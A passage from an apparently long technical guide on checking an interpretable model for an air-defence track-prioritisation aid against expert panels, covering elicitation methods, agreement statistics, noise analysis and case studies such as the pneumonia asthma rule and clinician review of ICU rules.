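Adding experts reduces random error but not the errors they share. Suppose each expert's typical error is 1 unit and the errors of any two experts correlate at 0.3. The typical error of the average of n experts is then

√(0.3 + 0.7/n)

This gives 0.66 for five experts, 0.61 for ten and 0.58 for twenty, and it never falls below 0.55. If the developers choose people with more varied backgrounds, so that the correlation is 0.1, the figure for five experts is 0.53. Five to ten people from different roles are therefore likely to be more useful than twenty from one squadron.

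For the aircraft aid, the panel could include operators who examine tracks, supervisors who are accountable for missed tracks, and air traffic controllers, who know the innocent reasons why aircraft leave their routes. Analysts who investigate aircraft afterwards would be especially useful if the model predicts outcomes.

Some panel members should have had no part in building the model. An expert who chose its criteria or designed its hierarchy may defend those choices, and experts whose decisions were used to train the model are likely to agree with it for that reason alone. The US Army officer Goerger reports in *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* that the organisation sponsoring a military model normally also ran its validation. It often chose experts partly because they were available, and they were not routinely trained for the task.

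### What to ask

The simplest question is about direction, such as whether an aircraft becomes more urgent, less urgent or neither if it flies faster and nothing else changes. The form should also allow "it depends" and "I don't know". An operator who answers "it depends" may be describing an interaction or a missing criterion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to admit ignorance once they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. This is another reason to question operators before showing them the model.

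Experts can also rank criteria by importance or choose between concrete cases. An operator might compare Track 1, the fast airliner on its route, with Track 2, the slow aircraft off its route, and say which to examine first. Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer (2008), in *A review of methods for capacity identification*, turn each answer into a mathematical condition. If the operator chooses Track 2, its score must exceed Track 1's by at least a small margin. They treat rankings of criteria and of interactions in the same way. These conditions can be used to fit a model or to test it, but an answer used for fitting is no longer an independent test.

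Time limits how many cases an expert can judge. Grabisch and colleagues say that people who build these models rarely ask an expert about more than 20 cases, although a complete ranking of 20 gives 190 pairwise comparisons. Renaud, Camargo and colleagues (2024), in *Nouvelle méthode d'identification paramétrique d'un modèle de préférence*, worked with a cheese maker who ranked four small sets of cheeses but refused to score them because he had already spent enough time. The researchers had to simulate a decision maker instead. Siskos, Desbordes and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated assessment of a robust Choquet integral preference model*, reduce the effort by choosing the comparison they expect to reveal most about the weights.

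If a model predicts outcomes, the developers should ask experts about risk. They can describe a subgroup and ask what happens to its members, for example how many of 100 aircraft that are near, off their route and silent on the radio would need a response. An easier question is whether the subgroup's risk is higher or lower than average. Clinicians have rated 126 rules from a medical model in much this way.

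### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose a simpler version of the aid uses a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 on deviation, 0.4 on nearness and 0.1 on speed. Nearness runs from 0 at 100 km to 1 at 0 km, so each kilometre closer adds 0.004 to the score. The developers then stretch the scale so that nearness is 0 at 200 km.

Each kilometre now covers half as much of the scale. To keep the tracks in the same order, the weight on nearness has to double relative to the others:

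| Criterion | Weight with a 100 km range | After doubling nearness | Weight with a 200 km range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Nearness | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Speed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The last column divides each figure by their total, 1.4. Nearness now has the largest weight instead of deviation, but the ranking of the tracks is the same. An operator therefore cannot say whether deviation matters more than nearness until somebody states how much of each is being compared.

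In swing weighting, the operator compares changes across the full range of each scale. They imagine a track at the least urgent end of every scale, such as an aircraft 100 km away, on its route and flying at 200 km/h. They then choose the scale on which a change to the other end, called a swing, would raise the track's urgency most. If this is the move to 50 km off its route, that swing gets 100 points. The operator might then give 80 points to a change in distance from 100 km to zero and 20 to a change in speed from 200 to 900 km/h. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives the original weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

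With the longer distance range, an operator who values every kilometre equally should give nearness 160 points instead of 80. Asking the question with both ranges shows whether the operator takes the range into account.

The aid's Choquet integral also gives weight to combinations of criteria, so asking about each swing separately is not enough. The developers can set the value of swinging all three criteria at 100 points and ask the operator what swinging only one or two would be worth. In the learned score from the previous section, the values are 20 for nearness alone, 15 for deviation alone and 65 for both together. An operator who values the pair far above the sum of the two separate values is describing an interaction. The developers keep the model's figures hidden until the operator has answered.

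### Measuring agreement and consistency

Kendall's W measures how far several people agree on a ranking. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every item has the same total rank. Suppose three operators rank four tracks, with 1 as the most urgent:

| Track | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
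| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5. The differences from it are −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and their squares add up to S = 35. For m people and n items without ties,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)] = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) = 0.78

Three people ranking four tracks at random would reach a W that high about 5% of the time, so ranking more tracks would give a firmer result. A low W can come from two groups with opposite views. If three supervisors all give one order and three operators all give the reverse, W is 0 although each group is unanimous. The developers should look at the individual rankings, grouped by role, before they average anything.

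Experts also disagree with themselves. To measure this, the developers can repeat some pairs of tracks days later, with left and right swapped so that the operator is less likely to recognise them. If an operator makes the same choice 80% of the time, and slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, each answer matches the operator's settled view with a probability p that satisfies

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

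This gives p = 0.89. Even a model that captured the operator's settled view perfectly would match only about 89% of the answers, so demanding 95% agreement would make no sense. Ten repeated pairs are too few to estimate one person's consistency well, but pooling results from several operators can give a usable figure.

### Weighting experts by performance

When experts estimate facts, such as the risk in a subgroup, the developers can test them on questions with known answers. Cooke's Classical Model uses the results to weight each expert's estimates. According to Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, it combines a calibration score, which measures statistical accuracy, with an information score.

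In the usual version, experts give three figures for each quantity: one that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and one that has a 5% chance of being too low. An operator might estimate how many aircraft lost radio contact last year. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For invented results on 20 questions, the standard formula gives:

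| True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.0 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The last expert's ranges were much too narrow and missed half the answers. Narrow ranges raise the information score, but an expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores. This expert's calibration score is so low that even tripling the information score would leave the weight close to zero. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

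SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion instead. Each expert first privately gives a range and a middle estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers, and the experts explain their differences. Finally, they agree on what an impartial observer who had heard the discussion would believe. The private round is particularly important in a military panel, where junior officers may hesitate to contradict a senior one. The developers should keep those first answers, because the agreed estimate can hide serious disagreement.

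The evidence favours using several experts more clearly than it favours weighting them. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2021), in *A comparison of prior elicitation aggregation using the classical method and SHELF*, compared Cooke's method, SHELF and equal weights on judgements for a clinical trial. They found that all three outperformed the individual experts. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* repeatedly left out one question with a known answer, set the weights using the others, and tested them on the missing one. Cooke's method and equal weights both outperformed the best expert, but Cooke's method's performance dropped considerably under this test. Weights can therefore look better than they are when the same questions are used to set and test them.

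Performance weights are meant to reduce the influence of confident people who are often wrong. However, experts must spend time answering test questions, and someone who accurately recalls last year's radio failures may not be good at judging an unfamiliar aircraft. Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe continuing disagreement about whether such weights are better than equal ones in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. With a small panel, equal weights are probably the safer default, and a few questions with known answers can still reveal who is badly overconfident. Cooke's method cannot be applied to pure preferences, such as how urgent a track should feel, because there is no correct answer to score experts against.

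### What experts know about their own weights

Researchers can ask people how much weight they give each factor, or infer the weights from their judgements. *Guessing means*, a teaching page on judgement, gives an example in which a judge predicts a mark from two letter grades. Regression on the judge's predictions gives weights of 1.96 and 6, so the second grade counts about three times as much as the first. If the judge claimed to treat the grades equally, that would conflict with the predictions.

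*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed research that compared the weights people said they gave to cues with the weights inferred from their judgements. The two often differed substantially. People overstated how much they used minor cues and understated how heavily they relied on a few major ones. An operator might sincerely list six factors but order tracks almost entirely by two of them.

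Later critics argued that the comparison could make people seem less self-aware than they are. Inferred weights are unreliable when cues vary together, as low speed and deviation did in the earlier example of a misleading log. Stated weights depend on the range of values the person had in mind for each cue. Tversky also describes a large body of evidence that logically equivalent ways of asking for preferences produce systematically different answers. Part of the gap between stated and inferred weights may therefore come from how the weights are obtained.

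Some later experiments also found that people who stated their weights poorly could often recognise their own set among other people's. This suggests that people know more about their policies than they can express in numbers. Developers can still record stated weights, but if these don't match the model, they should ask the expert about concrete cases before treating the mismatch as evidence of a fault.

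### Military experts judging simulated combat

The most detailed defence evidence on expert reviewers comes from simulations of soldiers' behaviour, which experts usually validate by watching the output and judging whether it looks reasonable. In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004) studied how well 182 US infantry officers did this. The officers watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and one defence in a model of an urban training site they knew. They answered 159 questions about individual subtasks, whole tasks, scenarios and overall performance.

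The researchers told some officers that they were watching the actions of real soldiers and others that it was a simulation. They also gave different groups a pass-or-fail scale, a five-point scale or a seven-point scale. They then looked for four patterns, which they called biases:

| Pattern | Officers |
|---|---|
| No definite answer to at least 20% of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Sticking to an early verdict despite later evidence | 30 (16%) |
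| An overall verdict out of line with the officer's own detailed ratings | 55 (30%) |
| Swinging against an early verdict and discounting evidence for it | 5 (3%) |

Of the officers, 97 (53%) showed at least one pattern of bias. Officers disagreed widely with one another on 50 of the 159 questions. Believing the soldiers were real did not significantly change how many officers showed a bias, but the rating scale affected accuracy and consistency. The pass-or-fail scale did better for whole tasks, scenarios and overall verdicts, but the results for subtasks are harder to interpret.

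When Goerger and colleagues removed the 97 officers, the average gap between the remaining officers' ratings and the answer key fell from 0.37 to 0.19. This does not justify discarding half of every panel, because the researchers set the cut-offs for bias themselves, and removing people with unusual answers tends to make the rest agree. One officer answered only 16 questions because, he said, the display did not show enough to judge. The researchers counted this as bias, but he may have been right about the display.

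The mismatch between detailed and overall ratings is more troubling, because it affected almost a third of the officers and does not depend on an answer key. It resembles the self-insight findings in that people's overall judgements did not match how they rated the parts. Goerger and colleagues recommend practice sessions, written definitions of each point on a scale, and software that warns experts when their overall rating does not fit their detailed ones. For the aircraft aid, the software should compare an operator's answers only with their own earlier ones, never with the model's.

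### Which answers can test a model

The best first question for experts is whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, since Dawes found that they are good at judging this. If operators from different roles independently say that straying off route makes a track more urgent, a model that treats it as making the track less urgent needs an explanation. Operators' choices between concrete tracks are also strong evidence for testing a model of their preferences, provided that they make the same choices when asked again and mostly agree with each other. Pairs on which the panel is divided should not count against the model, because no single ranking could match everyone's choices.

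Once the ranges are fixed, importance rankings are usable, but only for clear differences, such as a criterion that everyone ranks first and the model ranks last. Swing weights can show which criteria have large or small weights, but not whether a weight should be 0.30 or 0.35, because the same operator might give either figure on different days. Risk estimates deserve more trust when the expert has done well on similar questions with known answers, and a judgement such as "higher than average" is safer to use than a percentage.

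## Comparing the learned parameters with the experts' judgement

Once the panel has recorded its answers, the developers can compare them with the model's learned parameters. They compare the signs first, then the order of importance, the interactions, the shape of each curve and any thresholds. Experts are most reliable on the signs, and a mistake in them can make the later comparisons meaningless.

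### Signs and importance

A criterion's sign is right if the score moves in the direction the experts expect when the criterion changes. In a weighted sum that allows negative weights, reviewers only have to look for minus signs. A Choquet integral has no negative weights, so reviewers have to check the earlier step where developers decide which end of each scale counts as 1. Bresson and colleagues multiplied a criterion by −1 if it seemed to lower the score. If developers reverse the wrong criterion, every weight is still positive or zero. The fit will probably push that criterion's weight towards zero, so an unexpectedly small weight is a reason to check the scale. In the aircraft aid, nearness, speed and deviation all make a track more urgent, both in the model and in the operators' judgement.

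Importance is harder to read off, because deviation appears in three of the five terms in the aid's score. The importance index collects them. Labreuche defines it for the two-way Choquet integral as a criterion's own weight plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to:

importance of criterion i = wᵢ + ½ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + qᵢⱼ)

For the learned score, this gives:

- nearness: 0.20 + ½(0.30) = 0.35
- speed: 0.35 + ½(0.10) = 0.40
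- deviation: 0.05 + ½(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.25

The index is the criterion's Shapley value, an idea from game theory. Imagine raising the three criteria from 0 to 1, one after another. The index is the average amount that a criterion adds to the score, over all six possible orders. For deviation, the amounts are:

| When deviation rises | Number of orders | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.15 |
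| After nearness only | 1 | 0.45 |
| After speed only | 1 | 0.05 |
| Last | 2 | 0.35 |

Deviation's average importance is 0.25, but it adds nine times as much for a near, slow aircraft as for a distant, fast one. An operator thinking of only one of these cases could reasonably object to the average. The index does avoid one earlier problem, because deviation's importance is 0.25 in both equivalent versions of the aid's formula, even though they gave it different weights.

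The developers need the same index for the panel. Suppose that, with 100 points for swinging all three criteria, the panel's average answers were 25 for nearness alone, 20 for speed alone, 25 for deviation alone, 80 for nearness and deviation together, and 45 for each of the other pairs. Averaging each criterion's added points over the six possible orders of swinging them gives 0.40 for nearness, 0.20 for speed and 0.40 for deviation. If the developers had instead divided each single swing by the total of the three, speed would have come out at 0.29, and they would have understated the gap between the panel and the model on speed by almost half.

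Most of the disagreement between the model and the panel is about speed, which the model ranks first and the panel ranks last. Each set of figures adds up to one, so too much importance on one criterion makes the others look too low. To find out which criterion is responsible, the developers can leave out each one in turn and rescale the other two to add up to one. Without speed, the model divides importance between nearness and deviation 0.58 to 0.42 and the panel divides it equally, leaving a gap of 0.08. The gap is larger when they leave out deviation (0.20) or nearness (0.28).

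### Interactions, curves and thresholds

The interaction index measures how much more two criteria contribute together than separately. It equals p for a pair with a min term and −q for a pair with a max term. For nearness and deviation, the index is +0.30 in the learned score. The panel's answers give the same value, since 80 − 25 − 25 = 30.

| Index | Model | Panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of nearness | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
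| Importance of speed | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Importance of deviation | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Interaction of nearness and deviation | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Interaction of speed and deviation | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Interaction of nearness and speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, high speed can partly replace high deviation, but the panel treats the two as independent. The difference is small, and few people can value pairs of swings to within ten points, so it matters less than if one side had a clear positive interaction and the other a clear negative one.

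Operators can sketch the curves they expect before they see the learned ones. They might show urgency rising steeply once an aircraft comes within 60 km, while the learned curve rises mostly between 100 and 80 km. That would be a serious disagreement even if both sides gave nearness the same importance. The developers should also mark the stretches of each curve where the log has few tracks, because the S-shaped functions will look smooth there even though little evidence supports their shape.

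Faults in the data can produce odd features in a curve. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The predictions spiked at 38, but only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant wrote that the chart clearly showed the effect and that it "makes sense". NEUR-HCI's curves can only rise, so the same fault might appear there as a sudden step, or not at all.

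Thresholds come last because any change to a weight or curve moves the final scores to which they apply. Suppose the aid highlights tracks that score at least 0.50. Track 1, the fast airliner, scores 0.525 and is highlighted, but Track 2, the slow aircraft off its route, scores 0.475 and is not. With weights derived from the panel's answers, Track 1 would score 0.33 and Track 2 would score 0.545, so the aid would highlight Track 2 instead. The disagreement about speed therefore affects which aircraft the operator looks at first.

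### Whether the gap on speed exceeds the noise

Experts differ from one another, and a model fitted to a slightly different log would have slightly different weights. The developers need to know whether either kind of variation could explain the gap between the learned weights and the experts' judgement. They can measure the variation between experts from the panel's individual answers. To measure the variation between fits, they draw entries at random from the log, allowing repeats, until they have a new log of the same length, then refit the model to it. They repeat this many times and compare the resulting weights.

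With a panel of six and invented results, the comparison might look like this, where SD is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average:

| Criterion | Gap | Range of the six experts | SD between experts | SD between refits | Gap ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 1.1 |
| Speed | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 5.2 |
| Deviation | 0.15 | 0.24 to 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 2.7 |

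The noise combines the uncertainty in the panel's average with the uncertainty in the fit. For speed it is

√(0.058²/6 + 0.030²) = 0.038

The gap on speed is more than five times the size of the noise, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on nearness is about the size of the noise, so the developers can leave it alone. The gap on deviation is less clear, because a ratio of 2.7 is not overwhelming evidence with only six experts.

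The ratio describes the panel's average, so the developers should also check whether any individual expert agrees with the model. One expert gave deviation an importance of 0.24, almost exactly the model's figure, but none gave speed a value near 0.40. The developers should therefore investigate the gap on speed first, and resolving it may also narrow the gap on deviation. The cause could still be the log, the formula or the panel.

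Grouping the experts by role is as useful here as it was for the rankings. The practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed often described interpreting a model as comparing the views of people in different jobs, as well as comparing the model with one person's view. The developers could also fit a separate model to each operator's decisions, as Bresson and colleagues did for three people who judged the quality of arguments.

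### Why a stable weight can still be wrong

Bresson and colleagues fitted NEUR-HCI 100 times to a public dataset called CPU and recorded all 21 parameters, one for each of six criteria and one for each of their 15 pairs. The parameters hardly moved. The two largest averaged 0.169 and 0.168, with standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.008, and no parameter had a standard deviation above 0.011. A reader could safely say that those two were large, but not which was larger. Some of the smallest were too uncertain to have a clear sign, such as one that averaged −0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.006. (These parameters belong to a version of the formula with only minimums, where the weight on a pair can be negative.)

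For the car data, the researchers drew the learned model as a grid. Squares on the diagonal showed the importance of each criterion, and the other squares showed how strongly each pair of criteria reinforced each other, with darker squares for higher values. Safety was the most important criterion, followed by passenger capacity. These two strongly reinforced each other, while purchase price and safety did so to a lesser extent. The grid's main advantage is that someone who buys cars could check this at a glance. However, experts cannot tell from the shading whether a surprising value is larger than the noise, so reviewers also need the numbers.

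The 100 fits all used the same dataset, so they mainly show that training does not depend on a lucky starting point, and the weights could still be wrong. Refitting the income model would produce the spike at age 38 every time, because the fault is in the data. Likewise, the clicks that only cleared away trivial tracks would affect every fit to the aircraft log, and most fits to resampled versions of it.

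A stronger test uses data with a known answer. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes generating data from a simple known process, training a model on them and checking whether its interpretation recovers that process. Bresson and colleagues report that NEUR-HCI passed a test of this kind, exactly recovering the model that had labelled the artificial data. This is good evidence that the fitting method works when the data come from a hierarchical Choquet integral. Operators' decisions don't come from one, so it is also worth testing the interpretation on newly collected data, as Singh and colleagues suggest.

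### Inputs that share or swap weight

Checking one weight at a time can mislead even a careful reader when two inputs carry much the same information. Kaur and colleagues' dataset recorded each person's education twice, once as a category and once as a number. A model can split education's importance between the two columns, so each looks less important than education is. Only three of the 11 data scientists noticed.

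A split like this could hide the speed gap completely. If the developers had given the aid both airspeed and ground speed, which usually rise and fall together, the fit might have divided speed's importance of 0.40 equally between them. An operator who compared the 0.20 for ground speed with the panel's 0.20 for speed would see no gap. The developers can prevent this by adding up the importance of near-duplicate inputs before comparing it with the panel's figure.

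Inputs that are different but correlated can swap weight. In a linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is r, the uncertainty in each weight is larger than it would be with uncorrelated inputs by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

This is 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 7.1 when r is 0.99. If the correlation is positive, one weight tends to go up when the other goes down, so their total is much more certain than either weight alone. For example, one log might give weights of 0.30 and 0.10, and another 0.10 and 0.30. Refitting the model to resampled logs usually reveals this instability, but a fitting method that penalises extra inputs may keep the same input of the two each time. Its weight will then look stable even though the selection was nearly arbitrary.

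Two models can give nearly the same answers and still look very different. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) built two linear models of apartment prices, one using only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and the other using those two features and six more. The models were almost equally accurate, and for most of the apartments in the study they gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. But they would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether distance from the subway affects price, because only the second model includes it.

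One remedy is to replace correlated inputs with less correlated ones that the expert understands, as Singh and colleagues suggest for explanations of neural networks. For example, the aid could use ground speed and the difference between ground speed and airspeed, which is the effect of the wind. Operators can also judge pairs of tracks for which the correlated inputs would lead to opposite judgements, because only those cases show which input matters.

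### Whether people find errors by reading a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built their two models to test how people use a model's weights when they can see them. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public predicted the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. To test whether participants could spot errors, the researchers included apartments with unusual layouts, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced that apartment far too high because they added $350,000 for each bathroom.

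People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, although the researchers had expected them to catch this mistake more easily. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but their own estimates were less accurate.

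In the third experiment, participants made their own prediction before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a significant disadvantage. In the fourth, a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual also removed the difference. The researchers think that people had anchored on the model's price, or that the extra detail had distracted them from the strange layout. A long list of weights also made the model's predictions harder to guess. In the first experiment, people who saw two weights were off by $132,000 on average, while those who saw eight were off by $261,000, which was worse than people who saw no weights.

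These experiments show that displaying a model's weights is not enough to make people use them to find mistakes. The result may not apply to experts checking a model, because the participants were not property valuers and their task was to predict a price, not to criticise the model. A valuer who studied the weights might immediately object to $350,000 per bathroom.

The participants in Kaur and colleagues' study worked with models professionally, and their task was closer to a review. They used either charts of an additive model or SHAP, a tool for explaining opaque models. On average they found 2.5 of six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem.

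| Problem | What the researchers asked about | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few errors to learn from | How to improve the model, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages replaced with 38 | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice | Each education column and income | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours in arbitrary bands | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
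| One type of employer under three names | Type of employer and income | 1 of 11 |

Nearly all participants found the problem that the question pointed to. When the question only asked them to describe a relationship, most did so without raising a problem. They were fairly confident that they understood the charts, rating their understanding at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but its members were no more likely to mention suspicions and rated the model just as ready for use as those who saw the correct charts did. Only 1.9% of participants could accurately explain the score axis on the charts for single inputs. People with more experience of machine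 learning were more sceptical. Air-defence operators would know their subject better than these participants knew 1994 incomes, but they would probably find the charts harder to read.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, replicated an experiment on whether people accept an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust its predictions. They tested 280 people and added a readable model to see whether it would reduce people's reluctance further. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) is more relevant to finding a model's errors. Its 42 participants predicted bike rentals with a readable model trained on limited data, so they could beat it by spotting its systematic mistakes. The study compares help from a conversational assistant with a fixed set of questions and answers. It also notes that many evaluations of explanations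 use models that are already accurate, which leaves participants no errors to find.

### Asking for a prediction before showing the model

The apartment experiments are a reason to keep asking the experts for their own answers before showing them the model's during the comparison. The operator can sketch the curve they expect before seeing each one. Before seeing each score, they can say which of two tracks should come first and then which one the model will put first. If they predict the model's choice wrongly, they have misunderstood the model, so their approval of it means little. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants gave a similar reason for starting with an expectation: "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me".

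The review should show only a few parameters at a time, explain each in a sentence, and mark which sample tracks are unusual. Its questions should make operators look for failures. For example, operators should be asked which aircraft would come too high on the list if speed counted for 40% of the score, rather than whether the weight looks reasonable, which invites a yes.

Developers can also test the operators who review the model by rearranging labels, as Kaur and colleagues did. They could include one altered version of the model in the review, with the importance of two criteria swapped, and tell the operators afterwards. If most of the operators accept the altered version, their approval of the real one is weak evidence.

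## Finding out why the model and the experts disagree

The aircraft aid ranks speed first and the panel ranks it last, and noise is very unlikely to explain the gap. Until the developers know the cause, they cannot tell whether to change the log, the model or the operators' minds. The usual causes of such a disagreement could all arise in an air-defence log:

| Cause | How it could arise in the aircraft log |
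|---|---|
| Miscoded data | The software stores a missing speed as zero |
| A hidden cause | Storms push aircraft off their routes and also damage radios, but the log leaves out the weather |
| A proxy | The radar stands beside a restricted area, so nearness stands in for being close to that area |
| Past treatment or policy | Controllers radio every aircraft within 40 km, so few of those go on to need a response |
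| Chance | Three odd tracks determine the shape of a curve where the log has little else |
| A different objective | The log records which track an operator clicked first, but the panel judged urgency |
| Expert error | Operators remember one dramatic case and overrate the risk of similar aircraft |

These causes often act together. A hidden cause usually affects the model's weights through a proxy, because fitting can assign weight only to inputs in the log.

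### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) write in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.) The project still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

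The reason came from a less accurate method that learned if–then rules. Under one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider these patients very high risk, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

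The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, for instance by leaving out that input, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but as a visible negative weight that the researchers could change.

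The researchers were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with a few pairwise terms to 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The team suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s rules had not covered chest pain, and AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the neural network had probably learned that pattern without anyone noticing.

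Other odd features of the same model had different causes. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospitals had apparently entered both normal and unmeasured rates as zero. The curve for age jumped at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, but the second could be chance, since the estimates were less certain at that age. Caruana and colleagues suggest refitting the model to another sample to see whether the second jump persists.

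Whether the asthma pattern counts as an error depends on how the hospital uses the model. The pattern correctly predicts who will die under the usual care, but using it to decide who needs that care would be dangerous, because patients with asthma would lose the treatment that produced the pattern. Collecting the missing data by experiment would be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold treatment from people with asthma. Reviewers can instead ask staff what normally happens to such patients between the model's prediction and the outcome.

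### What fifteen clinicians found in 126 rules

The asthma rule was found because somebody happened to read it. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) made the search for such rules systematic in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. They used the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, with 17 measurements for each, to predict death in hospital. Their software fitted many small decision trees, turned the branches into about 2,000 rules, and kept the 126 that contributed most to the prediction. Each rule defined a subgroup, such as patients over 75 with low blood pressure and a poor consciousness score.

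Fifteen clinicians rated each subgroup's risk of death against the average on a five-point scale, without seeing the actual death rate. This took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers ranked the subgroups by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, then investigated those whose two ranks differed most. The ratings generally rose with the death rate, so large differences were unusual enough to be worth explaining.

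One of these differences exposed a miscoded variable. The clinicians expected far more deaths than had occurred among patients with the lowest scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The dataset gave every patient with a breathing tube the lowest possible score, because nobody could assess their responsiveness. A later release of the data let the researchers separate patients with a tube from those without one. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one.

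The breathing tube was also a hidden cause of a second disagreement. The clinicians rated patients with a high oxygen ratio, a sign of healthy lungs, as safer than the data suggested. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Almost none of the patients with missing values had a tube, but about 60% of those with real readings did. A value slightly above the average therefore meant that it was a real reading, so the patient probably had a tube.

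The researchers settled the question by splitting the patients with a ratio above 337 by intubation. Only 4.6% of those who were not intubated died, as the clinicians would have expected, but 13% of those who were intubated did. The oxygen ratio was the most important variable both in the clinicians' ratings and in a separate model of the deaths, so if the researchers had compared only importance, they would have found perfect agreement on the variable whose meaning was most misleading.

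In other cases the clinicians seemed to be wrong. They underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen and high bilirubin, two blood measurements that other research also links to death. They also seemed to overestimate the risk for patients over 80 whose other measurements were reasonably good, but this is less certain. Doctors may admit only the fitter over-80s to intensive care, so the clinicians could still be right about old people in general, though not about those in the data.

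Gennatas and colleagues then removed the most disputed rules, a group at a time, and tested what was left:

| Test data | Effect of removing the most disputed rules |
|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the original records | Accuracy fell |
| The original patients, after the database's managers had recoded their measurements | Accuracy rose |
| New patients from the following four years | Accuracy rose |

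Accuracy on the recoded and later data fell when the researchers filtered too heavily, keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement. With a moderately reduced set, the model reached its best performance after training on about 400 patients instead of 800. The benefit disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the recoded data.

Developers relying on the ordinary held-out test would therefore have kept the bad rules, because the held-out patients had the same miscoded scores. These results show that expert review protected the model against changes in coding and practice at one hospital, but because all the patients came from there, they do not show that it would help elsewhere.

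### One disputed rule with several explanations

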